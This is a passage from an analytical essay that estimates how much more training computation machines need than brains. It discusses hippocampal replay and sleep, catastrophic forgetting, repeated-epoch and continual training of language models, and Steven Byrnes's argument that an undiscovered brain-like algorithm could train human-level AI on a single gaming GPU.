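The last row is hard to accept, because such a network would use 100 times as much computation as the brain does at 1e15 FLOP/s. The other two rows are more plausible, and strong regularisation would make a large network with little data less wasteful than the law implies. A reasonable central value is −0.5, with a range from −2.5 to 0.

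This advantage lasts only while there is more data to collect. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. For a skill that few people have written about or recorded, a developer, like the brain, may already have plenty of computation but little data. The adjustment for that skill would then be close to zero.

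## Comparing replay and sleep with retraining a model

A learner that can't collect more data can go over what it already has. Brains seem to do this by replaying recent experience, partly during sleep, and developers do it by training a model on the same text several times. Neural networks also tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and replay helps with this too. Both uses of replay take computation, so it affects the efficiency multiplier as well as the data gap.

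### How a network forgets

An example network has a single output, which should be 1 for birds that fly and 0 for birds that don't. It has inputs for feathers, wings and a beak, which every bird has, and one input for each species. Every input is 1 or 0, the output is the weighted sum of the inputs, and all the weights start at 0.

The network first learns that robins fly. A robin switches on four inputs, so gradient descent raises their weights equally to 0.25, giving an output of 1. The network then trains on penguins alone. Its output for a penguin starts at 0.75 because penguins share three of the robin's four inputs. Gradient descent brings this down to 0 by lowering each of the penguin's four weights by 0.1875. Three of those weights are also used for robins, so the network's output for a robin falls from 1 to 0.44.

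| | After robins | After penguins alone | After alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of feathers, wings and beak (each) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Weight of the robin input | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Weight of the penguin input | 0 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Output for a robin | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Output for a penguin | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The network can store both facts, and training that alternates between the two birds finds weights that fit both, but it takes longer. If each correction removes the whole error for one bird, the network learns about penguins in one correction but forgets robins, while getting both errors below 0.01 takes 16 corrections.

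McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Ordinary language model training mostly avoids it by shuffling the data, so that every update mixes many subjects. A brain can't shuffle its experiences because they arrive in the order they happen. A child, for example, may spend a week by the sea and then not see it again for a year.

### A fast store that teaches a slow one

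The best-known account of how brains cope is the theory of complementary learning systems, set out in detail in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995). On this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, can store an event after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. The hippocampus later replays the event to the neocortex, whose synapses change a little each time. *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland and Goddard, 1996) describes these replays as alternating with ongoing experience, much as training alternated between robins and penguins above.

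The hippocampus can learn fast because it represents each event with a small set of active neurons, and two events share few of them. A new memory therefore changes few of the synapses that hold an old one. The same separation makes the hippocampus bad at learning what many events have in common, which the neocortex does instead.

Much of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. The patient known as HM could hardly form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus on both sides. He also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intelligence seemed intact. In severe cases, patients lose memories going back 15 years or more. They can still learn skills that build up gradually, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror.

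Animal experiments make it hard to explain the pattern as simple fading. In two studies, rats performed at chance if their hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience, while later damage did much less harm. These rats therefore remembered older experiences better than recent ones, which suggests that something had moved or strengthened the older memories before the damage.

Not everyone accepts the theory. Nadel and Moscovitch argued in 1997 that vivid memories of particular events always depend on the hippocampus, however old they are. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory, accepting that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge, and proposing that replay can favour the experiences that matter most to an animal's goals. If they are right, learning needs less replay as knowledge grows, so an adult would need less than a child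 to learn a new fact about penguins.

### What the hippocampus replays

Researchers can observe replay because many neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, each fire only in a particular spot as the rat explores. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton found that place cells that had fired together during exploration also tended to fire together during later sleep. In 2002 Lee and Wilson showed that place cells in sleeping rats repeat whole firing sequences in order, about 20 times faster than when the rats were running. Many replays occur during ripples, which are bursts of very fast electrical activity that last around a tenth of a second.

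Several groups have interrupted replay to test whether it matters. In 2009 Girardeau and colleagues gave rats a short electrical pulse in the hippocampus whenever a ripple began during the hour of rest after training. These rats learned which arms of a maze held food more slowly than rats that received the same pulses outside ripples. Ego-Stengel and Wilson found a similar result in 2010 when they had each rat learn two mazes and interrupted ripples after only one. In 2019 Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues artificially lengthened ripples, and the rats' memory improved.

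The experiments are good evidence that ripples help animals learn. They are weaker evidence for the theory's central claim, because a pulse that stops a ripple also stops everything else in it. They don't show that the order of the replayed events matters, or that the neocortex learns from those events.

Replay is also selective. Singer and Frank reported in 2009 that reward increases it. Gupta and colleagues found in 2010 that rats sometimes replayed a part of a maze they had not visited recently, and even shortcuts they had never taken. In 2024 Yang and colleagues found that the trials mice replayed just after a reward were the ones they replayed again in their sleep. The brain thus seems to select what it rehearses, whereas another pass through a training set repeats every example.

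Replay takes little computation because it is fast. If a sleeping person had one replay every two seconds for eight hours, each lasting a tenth of a second at 20 times normal speed, the 14,400 replays would cover eight hours of experience, or half the waking day, in 24 minutes. That number of replays is probably generous, because many ripples in rats contain no recognisable sequence. At 1e15 FLOP/s, they would take 1.4e18 FLOP, less than 2% of what the brain performs in a day. Retraining a model on ordinary text offers no such saving, since a repeated token takes as much computation as a new one. But a replay at that speed presumably leaves out most of the detail.

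### What else sleep may be for

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed a different role for sleep in their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. They argue that learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, which takes energy and space and eventually leaves little room to learn more. In their account, deep sleep then weakens synapses overall. Strong connections stay stronger than weak ones, and the weakest, which they regard as noise, are lost.

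The best direct evidence comes from a 2017 study by de Vivo and colleagues, who measured 6,920 synapses in the cortex of mice under an electron microscope. The area of contact between neurons was about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking, although the largest synapses did not shrink. Critics point to experiments in which sleep strengthened connections. Chauvette and colleagues reported in 2012 that the cortex of cats responded more strongly to signals after deep sleep. In 2014, a team led by Wen-Biao Gan found that mice grew new connections on particular dendrites when they slept after learning to balance on a rod. Both sides could be right, because the average synapse can shrink while a few specific ones grow.

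Developers already shrink a network's parameters with weight decay, as Kim and colleagues did, which is similar to weakening synapses during sleep. Weight decay adds almost no compute. If each update uses a million tokens, training takes 6 million FLOP per parameter per update, and shrinking the parameter adds one or two. So if the main purpose of sleep is to weaken synapses, a machine can get the same benefit without spending a third of its time on it.

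### Several passes over the same data

For a language model, the simplest form of replay is another pass through the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* compares two training runs of a model with 8.7 billion parameters. One run went through 44 billion tokens four times, and the other went through 178 billion tokens once. Both runs used the same amount of computation, but the repeated run needed only a quarter of the data and ended with a loss just 0.5% higher.

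Saving more data takes much more compute. In the same experiments, extra passes gave useful gains up to about 16 passes, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) puts the limit at 40. With only 100 million different tokens, larger models and more passes cut the loss by more than half, but the best result took about 7,000 times as many FLOP as a single pass with a network of the compute-optimal size.

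Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model that had repeated its data, they worked out how much fresh text the same model would have needed to reach the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, at

number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24.

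This gives about 6 passes for the illustrative model, which has 30 training tokens per parameter. The formula comes from networks with at most 361 million parameters, so it is only a rough guide for a model with a trillion.

When the amount of text is fixed, larger networks benefit from fewer passes over it. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If that trend continued, a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would gain very little from repeating a childhood's words. Strong regularisation makes more repetition useful, and with it Kim and colleagues still got the best results from 8 to 16 passes when their networks had up to seven times as many parameters as unique training tokens. But a brain has 500,000 synapses per word, so plain repetition can't be what makes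 its replay useful.

The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong trained a model on one chunk of text several times before moving to the next, its loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than with the repeats spread out, even though it had seen the same tokens the same number of times. Interleaving therefore helps language models much as McClelland and colleagues proposed it helps the neocortex.

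### Adding knowledge to a trained model

A developer who gets new data after training a model faces the same problem as the network that learned about penguins. Programs that learn games were among the first to address it with replay. Kumaran told R&D World that the theory of complementary learning systems had inspired parts of DeepMind's Atari player, which kept recent play in a memory buffer and mixed it into later training. The 2015 version trained on 32 stored actions for every four new ones, so it used each moment of play about eight times.

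Storing old data isn't always possible. In generative replay, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second network learns to produce imitations of the old examples, which replace the originals in later training. This is closer to what a brain must do, since it keeps no exact recordings. However, training the second network takes extra compute, and its mistakes can build up as it learns from its own imitations.

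Language models need little replay when there is a lot of new text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) back to its earlier level, then continued training on hundreds of billions of new tokens. Making old text 5% of the mixture was enough to match a model retrained on everything when the new data was also English, and 25% was enough when it was German. The English result held for a model with 10 billion parameters.

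Many small updates are harder. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, one after another. Models that trained only on the newest month forgot much of the older text. Models that also trained on a fixed share of older text, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, performed nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computation. However, replaying older text made the models worse at answering questions about fast-changing software, where old knowledge is often wrong.

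Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay takes more work as a model's experience grows. They tried to make it unnecessary by giving a model with 1.3 billion parameters a memory of a million slots, only a few of which are used for each token. To teach the model a new fact, they change the 500 slots that are used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. This resembles the way the hippocampus keeps events apart. After the model had learned 1,000 facts, its score on a separate set of questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change every parameter. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to models that were trained without them, and also reports little forgetting.

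Another approach uses the model as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues give one copy of a model a worked example, then train another copy, which hasn't seen the example, to respond as the first would. The second copy trains on its own output, which stays close to what the model already does and so disturbs less of its knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model learned three skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. It also learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training, and answered 89% of questions about them fully correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 80%, and training on articles about the disasters reached 9%. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method, with which a model learned a new set of coding problems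 with little loss of other abilities.

These results weaken the claim that gradient-trained networks can't keep learning, but the tests covered much less than a person learns over a working life. Three skills and 1,000 facts are about what a new employee might pick up in the first few weeks. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that some forgetting remains, and that a 3-billion-parameter model was too weak to teach itself well.

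### The cost of an update

Suppose the illustrative model, with 1e12 parameters and 3e13 training tokens, has to learn from 1e9 new tokens. Training on the new tokens alone takes 6 × 1e12 × 1e9 = 6e21 FLOP. Replaying ten old tokens for each new one multiplies this by 11, and full retraining takes 1.8e26 FLOP.

| What the model trains on | Total FLOP | FLOP per new token | Time for a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s |
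|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens only | 6e21 | 6e12 | 70 days |
| New tokens, with ten old ones for each | 6.6e22 | 6.6e13 | 2 years |
| Everything, from scratch | 1.8e26 | 1.8e17 | 5,700 years |

A brain performs about 9e19 FLOP in a day, including 3e19 during the third of the day spent asleep. Even the update that needs the least computation takes 70 times the brain's daily total. But the update covers a billion tokens, five times as many as a person encounters by adulthood, while a person encounters only about 31,000 words in a day. The brain therefore performs 2.8e15 FLOP per word. Per new token, the model uses about a fortieth of that with heavy replay and about 64 times that with full retraining.

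So a model takes more computation per new token than a brain only when it is retrained from scratch for a small amount of new material. If the developer waits until there are 64 billion new tokens, even full retraining takes no more than a brain does.

The difference between replay and full retraining grows with the number of updates. A model that learns from a billion new tokens every month for ten years needs 120 updates. If each update replays ten old tokens for every new one, all 120 take 7.9e24 FLOP, about 4% of the original training compute. Full retraining each time would take 2.2e28 FLOP, or 120 times the original. Someone who assumes the wrong update method could therefore be off by two orders of magnitude when comparing a machine's whole working life with a person's.

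The calculation assumes one pass over the new tokens, which may not be enough to learn them, since plain training on the disaster articles scored only 9%. To do better, Shenfeld and colleagues first turned the articles into a set of questions and answers about five times as long. Their method then took 2.5 times as many FLOP as ordinary fine-tuning, so the update needed at least 12 times as much compute as one pass over the articles. Lin and colleagues rewrote each fact in 64 different ways. Learning something properly from little text seems to require a lot of processing per word, which brains also do.

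### People and models learning the same facts

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave the same new material to people and to three open language models with 67 to 70 billion parameters. The material was eight true-or-false statements about which of five famous Americans, including Einstein and Lincoln, was better or worse at chess. The statements compared only neighbours in an invented ranking and always named each pair in the same order.

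People took about 10 repetitions on average to get more than 90% of the answers right, and fine-tuned models took 35. Models that had the statements in their prompt took two.

The larger difference appeared on questions that neither group had practised. People got 86% to 90% of all the test questions right, and the fine-tuned models got 73% to 79%. The models were perfect on the learned statements but did no better than guessing when a question reversed the order of the names. For example, a model that knew Lincoln was better than Einstein couldn't tell whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln. The comparison slightly favours people, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the statements well enough.

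The models use less computation than a person for the learning itself. If each statement is 20 tokens long, 35 repetitions of the eight statements and two fillers come to 7,000 tokens, or about 3e15 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters. If a person spends five seconds on each statement, 10 repetitions of the same set take 500 seconds, or 5e17 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP/s. The person uses about 170 times as much computation, but less than a third as many repetitions, and gains more useful knowledge.

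Some of that extra computation went into reorganising the material. About half of the participants said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, and these people were faster and more accurate, although nobody had told them to. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking into a model's prompt, the model answered almost every question correctly. The models could use a good summary but didn't make one during fine-tuning. Han and McClelland suggest that human learning works more like a reasoner with a separate memory, which retrieves old experiences and rewrites them in a better form. A developer can have a model do this before training it on new facts, but generating the extra text takes more computation.

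### What replay does to the multiplier

The defender of current methods who debated driving with Byrnes believes replay is one reason why brains need so little data. If that is right, a developer who copied replay would need less data but use more FLOP, which would raise the multiplier. Using each moment eight times, as the Atari player does, would add 0.9 orders of magnitude compared with using it once, and replaying ten old tokens for each new one would add 1.

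Byrnes objects to using replay to explain the gap between people and machines. He argues that someone going over a memory of yesterday is mostly not paying attention to what is in front of him, so replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it. He accepts that repeated passes over the data are useful to a developer with little data and plenty of computation, but thinks they are irrelevant when comparing people with machines.

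A strong objection to counting replays as extra data for the brain is that the brain's total computation already includes every daydream and every night's sleep. But replay can still explain part of the brain's sample efficiency if revisiting an important event teaches more than experiencing a dull one for the first time. Replay during sleep also displaces little new experience.

A machine doesn't need replay if its developer has all the data at the start. The developer can shuffle the data, which prevents forgetting without extra computation, and can use fresh text instead of repeats wherever there is enough of it. The machine then avoids computation that the brain has to do, but this changes the multiplier only slightly. Even if all the computation the brain does during sleep, a third of its total, served purposes that a machine doesn't have, leaving it out would lower the multiplier by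 only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

A machine that has to learn from a limited stream of experience in the order it arrives, as a household robot might, would need replay or something like it throughout its training, so the adjustment could reach +1. For a model that trains mainly on a large, shuffled collection of data, an adjustment of zero fits the evidence best. The multiplier covers learning only up to human-level ability, so the compute for later updates should be counted separately, in any estimate of what it would take to keep such a machine up to date.

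## Weighing the claim that brains use a better procedure not yet found

Replay reuses experiences a learner has already had. A learner that can predict the results of its actions can also practise on experiences it has never had, and Byrnes thinks this is part of how people learn so well from so little. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that AI researchers have not yet found the kind of learning algorithm the brain uses. Once they do, he expects them to train human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming GPU. The efficiency multiplier for such a machine would then be below 1, whatever it is for today's language models.

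### One learning algorithm for the whole cortex

Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. In his view, its about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, all learn in the same way, whether they handle vision, movement or language. The genome is small, so the design has to be fairly simple. The design has also changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans have since used it to invent farming, science and rockets.

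Nobody knows how these units work, and the dozens of theories about what each layer does contradict one another. Byrnes points out that programmers could turn a complete and correct theory into a program with all the abilities of the cortex, but so far people have built only toy simulations. He infers that at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

He expects it to be a form of *model-based reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and comes to prefer the ones that lead to reward. A model-based learner also builds a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to judge actions before trying them. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text instead. Byrnes notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language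 model trained on text without grammar would not. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the children had each other to talk to.)

All this is a good argument that the brain's algorithm is unknown, but it doesn't show that the algorithm needs little computation.

Byrnes answers the common objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm by arguing that a simple idea can take a long time to find. He concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear in sudden jumps, but cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These examples support his point, though neither attracted anything like the money now going into AI. Byrnes expects language models to play only a small part in the discovery,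 as research aids much like a programming library. If they do more, the algorithm could be found sooner than he expects.

### From the brain's speed to a gaming GPU

Most of the reasoning behind the GPU estimate is in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, which is about running an AI rather than training one. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming GPU when Byrnes wrote in January 2023, performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s, close to the 1e14 he treats as a very conservative upper bound. The card also reads 1,000 gigabytes a second from memory. Byrnes thought an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second.

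He gave 75% odds that a PC with one such card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gave 85% odds that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such an AI at no less than a fifth of human speed. In both cases, he assumed that researchers had already spent about three years improving the algorithm.

Byrnes raised the memory estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books nearly word for word. The text alone would take up about 3 gigabytes. He now prefers an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. That is more than an RTX 4090 graphics card can hold, and the card could read that much data only ten times a second. He kept his odds the same, partly because a person thinking about one thing uses only a small part of what they know.

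If one card can run the brain's algorithm at human speed, it can train an AI in the time a childhood takes, or sooner if the algorithm runs faster than that. Byrnes assumes at least a 100-fold speed-up from faster processing, learning in many places at once and cutting out the time that children waste. He thinks training on a single gaming card might take many months, and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, a data-centre chip, for a couple of weeks. He says training would need 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. GPT-4, trained that year, took about 2e25 FLOP.

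The table converts these versions into adjustments, with the brain at Carlsmith's central figure and at Byrnes's upper bound.

| Version of the estimate | Training FLOP | Adjustment, brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Adjustment, brain at 1e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 for a year | 2.6e21 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Ten H100s for two weeks, at 5e14 useful FLOP/s each | 6e21 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2e22 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

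The claim is startling partly because the figure used for the brain is low. If the brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, the machine needs between a third and a twenty-fifth of the brain's computation, which is a bold but not absurd claim.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes argues that a program that runs the brain's algorithm directly should need far fewer operations than Carlsmith's method suggests, because that method estimates the computation needed to imitate neurons on a chip. Byrnes also thinks Cotra's +3 involves double counting, because it adds a penalty for the clumsiness of human engineering to Carlsmith's figure, which already estimates the computation needed to do the brain's work on a computer.

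That criticism works if the machine runs the brain's own algorithm. Byrnes assumes this for the sake of argument but admits that he doesn't exactly believe it. A machine that learns in some other way may need more data or more steps, which Carlsmith's figure doesn't account for.

Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and will make up for it with scale. Cannell told him that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. Another critic argues that the chemistry that lets synapses learn is complicated, and so estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, compared with Byrnes's estimate of about 1. At that rate, a childhood would take 6e25 FLOP, which a 4090 GPU would need about 23,000 years to perform.

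### The ratio of training to running

Byrnes noticed an odd difference between brains and AI in the ratio of computation used for training to computation used in a year of work. For a human raised from birth to be a 20-year-old engineer, the ratio is about 20. Karnofsky had put it at "several hundred million" for AI, which is about seven orders of magnitude higher. Byrnes had no good explanation and mostly dismissed the gap as a difference between algorithms.

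Writing the ratio out makes it less mysterious. Training a language model takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while running it takes only the 2 FLOP of the forward pass, so

training ÷ one year of running = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens handled in a year.

The number of parameters cancels, so the ratio compares how much experience a learner needs with how much it handles in a year. This makes it another form of the data gap. The illustrative model trains on 30 trillion tokens. If one copy handles ten tokens a second, it processes about 3.2e8 tokens in a year, and the ratio is roughly 300,000. This is four orders of magnitude above the human ratio. Karnofsky's figure was seven orders of magnitude above it because he was extrapolating to a far larger training run.

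Byrnes's case depends heavily on the human ratio, because with a ratio of 20, anyone who can afford to run an AI for a few decades' worth of work can also afford to train one. But a machine has that ratio only if it learns from about as little experience as a person does. The gaming-GPU estimate therefore holds only if a brain does little computation per second and the new algorithm matches the brain's sample efficiency.

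### How a learner practises inside a world model

A program starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches square 5. For each square, it keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect from there, called the square's value. All the values start at 0. After each step to the right, the program sets the previous square's value to the reward from that step plus the new square's value.

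On the first walk, only the value of square 4 changes, because the step from there brings the reward. On the second walk, the value of square 3 rises to 1, since square 4 now has a value of 1. Square 1 gets the right value after four walks, or 16 real steps.

A program with a world model needs only one real walk:

1. It records every step: the situation, the action, the reward and the new situation.
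2. It trains a network to predict the reward and the new situation from the old situation and the action. This network is the world model.
3. It picks a recorded situation as a starting point, chooses an action and lets the world model predict the result. It then chooses the next action from there, and so builds up an imagined walk.
4. It updates its values from the imagined walk exactly as it would from a real one. Most such programs also adjust a policy, the part that chooses actions.
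5. It returns to the real corridor now and then, to collect new data and correct the model's mistakes.

Three imagined walks now complete the learning. The program still made 16 updates, but only four of its steps were real. It also had to train the world model and make 12 predictions with it, so it used more computation in total.

A program that chooses well what to imagine can save computation too. If it works backward from the reward, it needs just three imagined steps, from squares 3, 2 and 1, and makes seven updates in all instead of 16. The right order is obvious in a corridor, but in a kitchen or a conversation, finding the few things worth imagining may take as much computation as it saves.

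### Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2

The defender of current methods who debated driving with Byrnes cites two lines of research as examples of how much real experience a world model can save. One is the Dreamer series by Hafner and colleagues. DreamerV3, from 2023, was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Collecting one takes thousands of actions, with few rewards along the way.

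Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), never played the game during training. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict how the screen would change after each mouse or keyboard action. It then practised entirely inside those predictions, with events marked in the recordings as rewards. Dreamer 4 was the first program to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and it did much better than earlier programs that imitated human players with 100 times as much data. It still learned most of its ability to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the player's actions.

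Some of the computation needed to learn isn't counted, because the people who made the recordings had already worked out how to play. The comparison with earlier programs is also in hours of play, not FLOP.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses its world model to plan as well. Before each move, it samples a set of possible actions and simulates where they lead, running more simulations for the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old play with its latest model to learn more from it. On a test that allows about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, where 1 is the human score.

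EfficientZero V2's average score overstates how well it plays compared with people, because a few very large wins raise the average. In Demon Attack it scored 23,000 and the human score was 2,000, but in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored about 100 and the human score was 70,000. It beat the human score on 15 of the games. On nine of the others, people beat every program in the comparison, and those games mostly require exploring large mazes, waiting for the right moment or planning far ahead. People start with useful expectations about such games, so the programs' losses don't necessarily result from a flaw in the learning algorithm.

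### Whether imagined experience saves computation

Counting imagined steps as well as real ones gives

total computation ≈ real steps × (1 + imagined steps per real step) × FLOP per step.

If a method cuts real experience by a factor of 100 but adds 1,000 imagined steps for each real one, its total computation rises about tenfold. The defender expects most future gains in sample efficiency to require similar increases in computation. If so, the success of world models is not evidence for a learner that needs only a gaming GPU.

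Byrnes largely agrees on this point. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games. Byrnes imagines someone objecting that it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally. He would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. He is clearly right as far as the efficiency multiplier is concerned, because simulated games also take computation.

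Another participant asked whether people run vast numbers of mental simulations without noticing, much faster than real time. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible, and arithmetic supports him. At ten minutes each, AlphaZero's 40 million games would take about 760 years. Even at 20 times normal speed, the rate at which sleeping rats replay their runs, they would take 38 years without a break. Chess masters must therefore learn from far fewer games, real and imagined combined, than AlphaZero did. Good priors and a better algorithm could each explain some of this difference.

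The same participant suggested that a better algorithm might imagine the future in large steps, as people do, an ability called temporal abstraction. At ten decisions a second, an hour's journey to the airport has 36,000 steps, but someone planning it thinks of perhaps five: pack, lock up, catch the train, change once, check in. A world model that could move between such scales would need fewer examples and fewer predictions, saving both data and computation. He thinks EfficientZero comes closest to this among the designs he knows, though not very close, and that large language models probably do some of it when they plan.

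World models alone are unlikely to be the better procedure that brains use. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving networks inside learned simulations, and they still use far more driving data than a teenager does. AI companies have had less reason to build world models for programming and mathematics, because running a program usually takes less compute than predicting what it would do, and is more accurate.

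### At least a thousand times more than one GPU

In June 2026 the defender replied to Byrnes on the discussion forum LessWrong. The defender accepts that the code for human-level AI might fit in a few hundred lines, but concludes that the compute to train such an AI is unlikely to be within three orders of magnitude of what the best consumer GPU provides. The reasons given are that the world is large and complicated, and that most ways of learning from less data take more computation. The defender is much less sure about the compute needed to run the finished AI, which could be far smaller than the system that produced it.

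A thousand RTX 4090s running for a year perform 2.6e24 FLOP. If the machine's training takes at least that much, the adjustment is at least +0.6 with the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, or +1.6 at 1e14. The factor of 1,000 is a judgement, not a calculation. The essay also holds that known causes, such as priors, replay and the brain's size, seem sufficient to explain the data gap. That is optimistic, because size accounts for less than one of the gap's five orders of magnitude under the Chinchilla law.

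Byrnes answered that he bases his low estimate more on his view of how much computation the brain does than on sample efficiency. He agreed that it is coherent to think of the brain as an enormous language model, which would explain both its sample efficiency and why AI hasn't caught up. He rejected the idea because brains keep learning throughout life, do not learn by true imitation and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model. These differences make it likely that brains use another algorithm, but they don't show that it takes less computation. Byrnes leaves out some of the neuroscience he relies on, so readers can't check that part of his case.

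A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* raised a different objection about timing. The first working version of a new algorithm would be crude, and someone with a large cluster could get results from it long before anyone made it efficient enough for a gaming PC. The reader expects a much bigger machine to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before that point.

In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that most experiments happen on small machines, and that a university group or start-up that found the algorithm might improve it on the hardware it had. That could happen, but after 2022 investors would probably offer such a group a lot of hardware very quickly. A forecast of when human-level AI first arrives should therefore use the multiplier for an early version of the algorithm, whereas Byrnes's estimate is for a mature one.

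### Telling a missing algorithm from missing scale

If present methods lack only scale, larger networks should learn new skills from fewer and fewer examples with the same methods. If they lack an algorithm, a new method should appear whose performance improves faster as data or compute grows. This has a precedent in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM followed different curves. But the strong regularisation and ensembles that Kim and colleagues tested reduced the data needed by a fixed proportion and left the slope of the curve nearly unchanged.

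Small experiments may not settle whether brains use a better learning procedure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In their small-scale tests, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the team estimated less than another factor of 10 for innovations it hadn't tested. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. If some innovations help mainly in large networks, researchers working with toy models could already have a much better algorithm and not recognise it.

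The recent evidence is mixed. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data in the last few years. He thinks they improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. If he is right, scale has so far done little to improve sample efficiency. The evidence on the other side comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which present unfamiliar puzzles. The defender takes the results from the two years to mid-2026 as a sign that models with richer knowledge need fewer examples to work out a new pattern, and are approaching the number people need. That would be progress without the paradigm Byrnes describes, although solving a puzzle doesn't require a model to remember anything afterwards.

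Two experiments would be more decisive. One is Byrnes's proposal to give a general algorithm 18 years' worth of varied experience and then a few driving lessons. The other, based on his example of children who invent a language, would place many learning programs in a shared world with reasons to cooperate but no human language, and test whether they develop a grammar. In both, experimenters would have to record FLOP as well as experience, and repeat the test with larger networks. The results would favour Byrnes if the programs succeeded with little compute, and the defender if they succeeded only with larger networks.

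Some methods already save both data and computation. The clearest case from 2026 is the warm-up on moving patterns by Lee and colleagues, which reduced the tokens a model needed by a factor of up to 1.6. The model stayed the same size, so its training FLOP fell by the same factor. This gain is small compared with the distance from the illustrative model's +2.5 to the −1.5 in Byrnes's least extreme version, which would take about 20 independent gains of that size to cover. Progress on that scale has happened before. The improvement that Gundlach and colleagues examined was slightly larger than the whole distance, and it took 11 years without anyone copying the brain.

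For a machine trained with present methods, an allowance of +0.5 for a better procedure in the brain seems about right, and anything from 0 to +2 is defensible. Some of the evidence for this allowance is also evidence for innate priors, since either could explain why an adult learns a new skill quickly, and taking the top of both ranges would count that evidence twice. A machine that used the brain's own procedure would need no such allowance. Byrnes's negative values apply only to that case, so a forecaster should give it its own probability instead of averaging those values into the estimate for present methods.

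## Checking the multiplier against AI systems trained since 2020

When Cotra wrote her forecast in July 2020, nobody had trained a model with as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. Companies have since used about three orders of magnitude more than that, which matches her median for the lifetime anchor. We can therefore compare her +3 with the models they trained.

### Training runs in human lifetimes

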